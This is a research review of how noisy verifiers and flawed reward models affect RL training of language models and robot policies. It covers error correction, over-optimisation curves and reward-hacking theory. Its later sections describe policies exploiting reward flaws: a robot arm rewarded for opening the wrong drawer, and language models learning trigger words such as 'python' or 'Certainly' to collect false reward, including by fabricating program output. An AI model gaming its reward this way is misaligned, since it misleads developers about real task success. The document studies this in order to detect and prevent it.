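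In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that takes its baseline from a second trained network. They reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, giving right answers 0 and wrong answers 1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without the reversal. When they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

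Another of their experiments makes this look less impressive. They ignored the answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model went over its reasoning so many times that it ran out of room to answer. So most of the rise from 5% required no information about which answers were right. Peak accuracy was 5.6 points higher with accurate rewards than with phrase rewards, and 1.8 points higher with 40% of rewards flipped. By this measure, the noise removed about two thirds of the gain from knowing the right answers, although differences this small between peak scores could partly be chance.

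### Where noise changes the endpoint

The "rate, not fate" result assumes unlimited training and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, random errors change the objective to

$$J\,\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} + \rho^+ = J\Big(\mathbb{E}[r^*] - \tfrac{\beta}{J}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big) + \rho^+$$

The best policy under a noisy verifier is therefore the best policy under a perfect verifier with a penalty $1/J$ times as strong. If the reference policy is right 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, training with a perfect verifier multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{2}$, or 7.4, which raises accuracy to 76%. With $J = 0.4$ the factor is only $e^{0.8}$, or 2.2, and accuracy stops at 49% however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both derive the equivalent result for GRPO. The policy still improves on the reference,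 but it settles at a lower accuracy than with clean rewards.

Noise can cause large losses in accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, using a verifier that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones. Qwen3-4B scored 24.87% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 52.24% under clean rewards. With the same noise and benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points. Since $J$ was 0.3 for both models, it can't explain the difference. Some of the damage may also come from leaving out the usual clipping, which caps how far one update can change an answer's probability. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about six points.

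More computing does not necessarily close the accuracy gap caused by a poor verifier. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) reports a direct test of the prediction, in which two small Qwen2.5 models were trained on school mathematics with injected errors and varying numbers of answers per prompt. The gap persisted even with far more answers. This result does not clearly refute the equation, because more answers per prompt make each update less erratic but leave the average signal scaled by $J$. Only more or larger updates would compensate for that scaling.

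Some models tolerate much less noise. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, although the equation predicts only slower progress at $J = 0.4$. They attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, which limited its gains even with clean rewards. A policy that is nearly always wrong gets few useful updates, so random variation in its updates may do damage that an equation for the average doesn't capture.

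### Correcting for known error rates

If random errors scale the signal by $J$, a developer who knows the two error rates can scale it back. Wang, Liu and Li proposed this for reinforcement learning in general in 2018, in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*. For a verifier that outputs 1 or 0, their surrogate reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, an accepted answer receives a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. A right answer then averages $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 = 1$, and a wrong one averages 0, exactly as under a perfect verifier. However, the rewards have greater variance because the two possible values lie $1/J$ apart. At $J = 0.1$, a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10.

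Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, brought the idea to language models under the name backward correction. They added a forward correction, which reweights the terms of the gradient and needs only the false-negative rate. Each accepted answer gets a weight of $\rho^-$ and each rejected answer a weight of $-(1-\rho^-)$. The weights of right answers average zero, because the verifier accepts a share $1-\rho^-$ of them and rejects a share $\rho^-$. The weights of wrong answers average $-J$, so training makes those answers less likely, and the false-positive rate affects only how strongly it does so.

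A small language model can estimate the false-negative rate during training by rechecking answers that the rule rejected. Cai and colleagues found that forward correction converged faster than backward correction and was more stable under heavy noise. When false negatives depended on answer format, forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. With real verifiers, Gupta and Joshi reported gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

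Under GRPO, correcting rewards with the surrogate reward leaves the advantages unchanged, because standardising rewards within a group removes any constant the correction adds and any positive factor it multiplies by. El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this by either not dividing by the standard deviation or dividing by an estimate of what it would have been with clean rewards. With trained reward models whose error rates they measured beforehand, the version without division added 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics and at most 1.5 on programming.

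These gains may not come from removing noise. El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the version without division multiplies the reward part of every update by $1/J$. A higher learning rate with a weaker KL penalty would do the same. In one of their tests with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.04% with the correction, compared with 65.69% when trained with perfect rewards. They suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation. A weaker effective penalty could also explain the higher score, and a noise-free run with a smaller $\beta$ would help distinguish between these explanations.

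### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

All of these calculations assume that the error rates are the same for every question, which is false if the answer key is wrong for some questions. On those questions, the verifier rejects every right answer, so $\rho^-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-\rho^+$. $J$ falls further below zero the more often the policy's wrong answers match the key.

Suppose the answer key for a question is wrong, and the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and the key's wrong answer 40% of the time. The verifier then accepts 57% of the wrong answers ($0.4/0.7$) and rejects every correct one, so $J$ is −0.57. The key stays wrong each time the question comes up, so repetition reinforces the error instead of averaging it out. If half the keys in a dataset were like this and the other half were perfect, the average $J$ would be +0.21, even though training pushed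 the policy the wrong way on half the questions. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the underlying point that a label influences training only if the policy can produce an answer that matches it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested labels of this kind. They started with a dataset that Shao and colleagues (2025) had built from wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Shao and colleagues had reported that training the same model on these labels gave a MATH-500 score within five points of the score from clean labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro,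 GPT-5 and a symbolic checker, they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with incorrect labels.

Training on the cleaned-up wrong labels left the model 9.0 points behind clean training on MATH-500 and 8.5 to 10.0 points behind on competition problems. The gap grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. With half the labels wrong, the forward correction and several other modifications of GRPO did about as well as plain GRPO, and all were more than three points below clean training on MATH-500. One would expect this, since no single pair of error rates describes a dataset in which some questions have a $J$ of 1 and others a $J$ below zero.

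These results don't fit the equation neatly either. With every label wrong, $J$ was zero or negative on every question, yet training still raised the model's first-attempt accuracy. The gain was no larger than when Zhu and Kang rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required box, so the model had probably learned the format. When they allowed several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Training on random numbers as labels did much more harm, lowering accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points even though $J$ was barely below zero. A likely reason is that almost no answer matches a random number, and GRPO gives a very large advantage to the occasional one that does.

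Human annotation errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5 to 12% lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. These mistakes come from ambiguous questions and complicated data, which may well mislead the policy in the same way they misled the annotators.

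### When random rewards seem to work

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues also reported an apparent case of extreme tolerance of noise. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points when it was trained with rewards unrelated to its answers, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. The equation predicts no systematic change in the first case, because $J$ is zero. The gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

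Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations for why random rewards can improve a model's performance. Shao and colleagues favour clipping, which caps how much a step's probability can change in one update. If the cap on increases is 20%, a step with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a step with a probability of 0.9 is unaffected because its cap would be above 1. Random rewards can then reinforce what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which helps it solve mathematics problems.

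Another group blames contamination, since the model may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when shown the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a useful signal. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model, and also found them in some models outside the Qwen family.

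The question remains open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination explains the difference between old and new benchmarks well, but it does not explain how a meaningless reward would bring out memorised answers. Clipping provides a mechanism for that, so both could contribute.

Whichever explanation is right, a high score after noisy training is weak evidence that learning tolerates noise unless a run with uninformative rewards scores much lower. Rad and colleagues found such a gap in their programming experiment, where coin-flip rewards added 0.6 points and accurate ones added 8.0, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the information in the rewards.

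## The view that optimisation finds and exploits the errors

Selecting for high scores also selects for answers that the reward model overrates, even without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a model generates $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the answer with the highest score is selected.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose an answer's proxy reward is its true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if we choose the answer with the highest proxy reward from 16, its proxy reward averages 2.50. True reward and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that on average.

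| Answers to choose from | Proxy reward of the chosen answer | True reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The errors average zero over all answers, but the highest-scoring answers tend to have positive errors. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the value of the prize. This is regressional Goodhart, so picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample of $n$ answers still raises the true reward.

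Optimisation lowers true reward only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that this can happen with normally distributed scores when scores vary much more among wrong answers than among right ones. For example, suppose half the answers are right, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Then 94% of the answers scoring above 4 are wrong. Choosing the highest-scoring of three answers raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 59%, but the chance falls to 47% with ten answers and 11% with a hundred.

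*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection no longer increases true reward. Not every flawed proxy has such a threshold. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

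### What the theorems establish

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. They measured failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an ideal agent that knows the true rewards. In one of their examples, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

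If rewards can be corrupted in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst agent. The proof pairs each environment with another in which a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ while the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so behaviour that does well in one does badly in the other. The result is weak in practice because it allows observed rewards that are unrelated to the true ones.

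Everitt and colleagues therefore made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, possibly just two, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even so, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step can reach 0.99 out of 1 in the worst case. This holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that knows about the corruption and tries to infer the true reward. The second agent still settles in the state that looks best to it, and nothing it observes can reveal whether that state is corrupt. However, the theorem is about the worst environment that fits the assumptions, and such environments may be rare.

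The difficulty arises because the agent learns about a state only by visiting it. Everitt and colleagues show that a majority vote recovers a state's true reward if the agent can also observe that reward from other states, and if there are more than twice as many of these as could be corrupt. This helps with a faulty sensor whose errors depend on the agent's location, but it would not help with a judge that always overrates a certain kind of answer.

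Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe whatever path the optimisation takes. They define a proxy as hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it produces some ties but never reverses the true ranking.

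That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. One that always cleans just the kitchen earns nothing from the proxy and has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If the proxy and the true reward weight these differently, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

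The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It still holds for policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Almost any learned reward is hackable in this sense, but hacking is not necessarily likely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Under it, a proxy can be hackable because it underrates a good policy, even if training would never reach that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what developers worry about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than it started with. A policy that improves and then loses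 half its gains is over-optimised, but it is not reward hacking under this definition.

### The over-optimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far true reward departs from the proxy. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

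The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. The researchers plotted it against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

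Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss (this $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty). For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

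Larger proxy models did better. In reinforcement learning, they had a smaller $\beta$ and almost the same $\alpha$, so the gold score fell more slowly. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

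Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, so the researchers attribute it mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of a proxy on unusual answers. The experiment probably understates the problem, because any error that the gold model shares with its proxies counts as true quality. The researchers also note that they did not measure the gap between the labels and what people want.

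Other work has found the same pattern with different rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's verdicts are used as the gold score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached a gold score of 31.2% on a different medical benchmark around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72% and the gold score had fallen to about 28%. The loss was larger in science, where the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

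The 2022 study found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They assume that answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that a given prompt makes a fraction $p$ of them relevant. A policy that learns from $M$ comparisons and stays within a divergence of $K$ can then gain at most

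$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ term limits how selective the policy can be. The other term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the policy is trained with no information about the rest. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, optimisation can bring little further improvement.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew slowly, roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The exact form is less certain, because $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

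This bound explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. In the proof that the bound is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average proxy reward then equals its average true reward, so optimising the proxy harder does not lower average true reward. True reward can fall only if the reward model overestimates the reward of some answers that the policy can produce.

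### Which behaviour grows

The curves track a single average, so they cannot show which behaviours are replacing which. The solution of the KL-penalised objective can, since it scales each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, with $\beta$ once more the strength of the penalty. Adding this up over all answers with the same outcome $c$, such as "plausible but wrong", gives the outcome's new probability:

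$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big]}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Here $p_0$ and $\mathbb{E}_0$ refer to the policy before training. Under weak optimisation $\beta$ is large, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and therefore

$$\frac{p_\beta(c)}{p_0(c)} \approx 1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_0[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_0[r]}{\beta}$$

An outcome becomes more common if its average proxy reward is above the overall average, even if the right answers score higher. If the policy can exchange an outcome only for certain others, its average reward needs to be above the average for those others instead.

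Suppose a judge always scores a policy's right answers 0.9, its plausible wrong answers 0.7 and its obviously wrong answers 0.1. The judge ranks them correctly, but the plausible wrong answers score well above the policy's average of 0.38.

| Outcome | Judge's score | Before training | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 20% | 50% | 88% |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.7 | 20% | 30% | 12% |
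| Obviously wrong | 0.1 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

Moderate optimisation replaces obviously wrong answers with both right answers and plausible wrong ones. Strong optimisation selects the answers with the highest scores, which in this case favours the right ones. If a few wrong answers scored above 0.9, strong enough optimisation would favour them instead.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a version of this rule for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and shows that best-of-n behaves similarly. The size of the change also scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's initial probability, so something the policy almost never does grows very little at first. The rule is therefore most useful for errors that the starting policy triggers fairly often.

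### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on simulated robot tasks, where the simulator records what actually happened. In one task, a robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. If it fails but pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. In the other task, the arm must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of another colour nearby.

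They trained the robot's policy against two VLM reward models. Robometer takes eight frames of an attempt and outputs the probability that it succeeded. RoboReward-8B scores the same frames from 1 to 5. As a control, they trained the policy on the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts. The starting policy opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals of about 3 to 5 points either way.

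| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every Robometer run. The control rules out the possibility that they increased only because the robot got better at pulling drawers in general, including the wrong ones. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have thought training was working. From a second starting policy, Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. In the same test situations before and after those runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

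The effect also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials per condition and no further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on the simulator's measurement and 24.2% for the Robometer policies. The two kinds of training differed by 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

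### Why the reward model looked accurate

A common test of a reward model is how often a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Robometer managed this 85% of the time on the starting policy's attempts. Against wrong-object failures alone, the figure was 54%, barely better than a coin flip. Those were only 72 of the 424 failures. In most of the others the robot made little progress, and successes outscored them 91% of the time. The overall figure is simply the weighted average:

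$$0.17 \times 0.54 + 0.83 \times 0.91 \approx 0.85$$

The easy failures also explain the training result. Successes had an average Robometer score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both outcomes scored far above that average, so the rule predicts that both will become more common. Reweighting the starting policy's attempts to match the rise in reward gave predicted increases of 9.7 points for successes and 7.2 for wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. Some of the extra wrong-object failures may reflect new behaviour, which reweighting old attempts cannot capture.

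Robometer's scores seem to reflect the task but not the object. When the researchers rescored recorded attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", every score collapsed. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that had opened the top one.

Stronger selection produced the familiar fall in true reward. In a separate experiment, the researchers froze the robot's policy and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which makes the robot move differently. In one run against Robometer, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

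### A prediction made before training

The stacking task is a better test of the rule because predicting results correctly is harder than explaining them afterwards. The starting policy tended to choose a cube by its position, whatever its colour. The main alternative to stacking the decoy was therefore stacking the target, so the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. With a nearly red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second position, whichever cube was there.

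Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more common when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase when the target was in the first position but training mixed nearly red and blue decoys, because Robometer's scores then favoured the first position overall. All three predictions were correct. With the nearly red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. In the other two arrangements, they fell from 18% to zero, and task success reached 88% and 84%. The first two runs differed only in where the cubes stood, so whether the reward model's flaw harmed training depended on the cubes' positions.

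The researchers turned the rule into a check that developers can use before training. Developers run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the outcomes they compete with, the check predicts that training will make them more common. This takes 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video.

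The check was right in all nine studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. The nine studies are not independent, since four share one starting policy on the drawer task. The check works only for a failure that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces, so it would miss a trigger that the policy discovers later in training.

### Removing the false credit

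A stronger KL penalty would slow the growth of wrong-object failures, but it would not change which outcomes score above average. Luo and colleagues instead changed the frames given to the reward model, Robometer. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's state, reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have opened nothing, so it received a low reward. This method needs no labels and no retraining of the reward model.

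| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of competing outcomes | Wrong-object failures, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, original frames | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, re-rendered frames | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking with the decoy in the second position, original frames | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% to 69% |
| Stacking with the decoy in the second position, re-rendered frames | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% to 0% |

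Success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points, about as much as with the simulator's own measurement, and success at stacking rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

Rendering the frames again without resetting the objects did not help, so the benefit came from the reset. A simpler rule, meant to remove false positives, gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, this turned most successes into false negatives, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. Training with the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512 attempts.

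The repair works only if the simulator can put objects back and the instruction makes clear which ones should stay still. With a written answer, there is no similarly simple way to remove the part that earned undeserved reward.

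## Whether the policy can learn to trigger an error

Random flips mostly slowed training, while a robot learned to open the wrong drawer because its VLM-based reward didn't account for which drawer had opened. Those experiments used different tasks, models and rewards, so they can't establish that the kind of error caused the different outcomes. Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on a single task, changing only the verifier's mistakes.

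### One task, several faulty verifiers

The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps. Both models started at about 20% accuracy, and the problems were chosen to be of a difficulty at which training with a perfect verifier would raise accuracy to about 90%. Because a program can compute the right answer, the researchers could track the true reward and the verifier's error rates throughout training.

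In most runs, the verifier had one fault. With random faults, it accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected that share of right ones. With systematic false negatives, it rejected right answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, or right answers in English. With systematic false positives, it accepted any answer close enough to the right number, or any answer containing a particular word.

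Egashira and colleagues sort the results into four outcomes. In ideal training, the verifier makes almost no errors and the true reward rises to the model's limit. In delayed training, the true reward rises more slowly but eventually reaches a similar level. In a plateau, it levels off well below the ideal, and in a collapse, it eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the share of new problems that each model solved on its first attempt.

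| Verifier's fault | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers with the common formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
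| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind at the end of training, so "delayed" is a generous description. Systematic false positives did much more harm than this. Systematic false negatives were much milder because the policy could learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected everything in English, for example, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept learning.

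Once the policy had learned to produce near misses or to open with "Certainly", nearly every answer earned a reward of 1. GRPO then had no differences in reward to learn from, which caused the plateaus. The policy could still do the arithmetic. The Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" fault solved 90.0% of problems when given 16 attempts at each, compared with 91.0% after clean training.

With "python" as the trigger word, the policy wrote a short program, which it could not run, and made up the output. Every such answer earned full reward, so the policy stopped working through problems step by step, which was how it had reached right answers. Qwen then solved only 4.0% of the problems, even with 16 attempts.

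These patterns held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and the larger OLMo3-32B. Not all of them held for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that had ruined the other models had no effect on it. But rewarding near misses made it collapse at nearly every tolerance tested, probably because it could already get close to the right number.

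### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers lead to collapse, Egashira and colleagues measure whether the trigger tends to accompany right or wrong answers before training. Let $S_t$ be the set of sampled answers that contain trigger $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect verifier. The conditional advantage is the average

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

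In a group of four answers, two right and two wrong, a perfect verifier gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase has a conditional advantage of +1 if it appears only in the two right answers, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

They collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's answers before training. For each of 51 phrases, they then trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. Four of these runs illustrate the pattern.

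| Phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct working and led to a plateau, whether or not they were common at first. "Reason step by", a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage, led to collapse. The phrase comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to keep repeating the prompt without answering. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but was half as common. It died out, and the model ended up about as accurate as it would have been with clean training.

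Whether a bad phrase spreads or vanishes probably depends on whether the policy learns it before it learns to answer correctly. The reward alone doesn't explain why one phrase spread and the other vanished, because any answer with the phrase earns 1, the same as a right answer. If right answers become common early, nearly every answer already earns full reward, so adding the phrase gains little.

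The evidence for this account is fairly narrow. All 51 runs used one model and one task, 18 of them stopped before the planned 300 steps, and even the phrases described as rare appeared in one answer in twenty. Computing the conditional advantage requires a trustworthy verifier for at least a sample of answers, and a developer would have to know which triggers to look for.

### When a lower error rate did more harm

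A verifier that accepts fewer wrong answers at the start of training can still lead to worse training. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with versions that accepted near misses only above it or only below it. The one-sided verifiers accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start, but training with them went worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers attribute this to one-sided errors pushing the policy consistently towards overestimating or underestimating, whereas errors on both sides don't favour a direction.

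How reliably the trigger works also matters. When "python" earned the false reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely. Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier.

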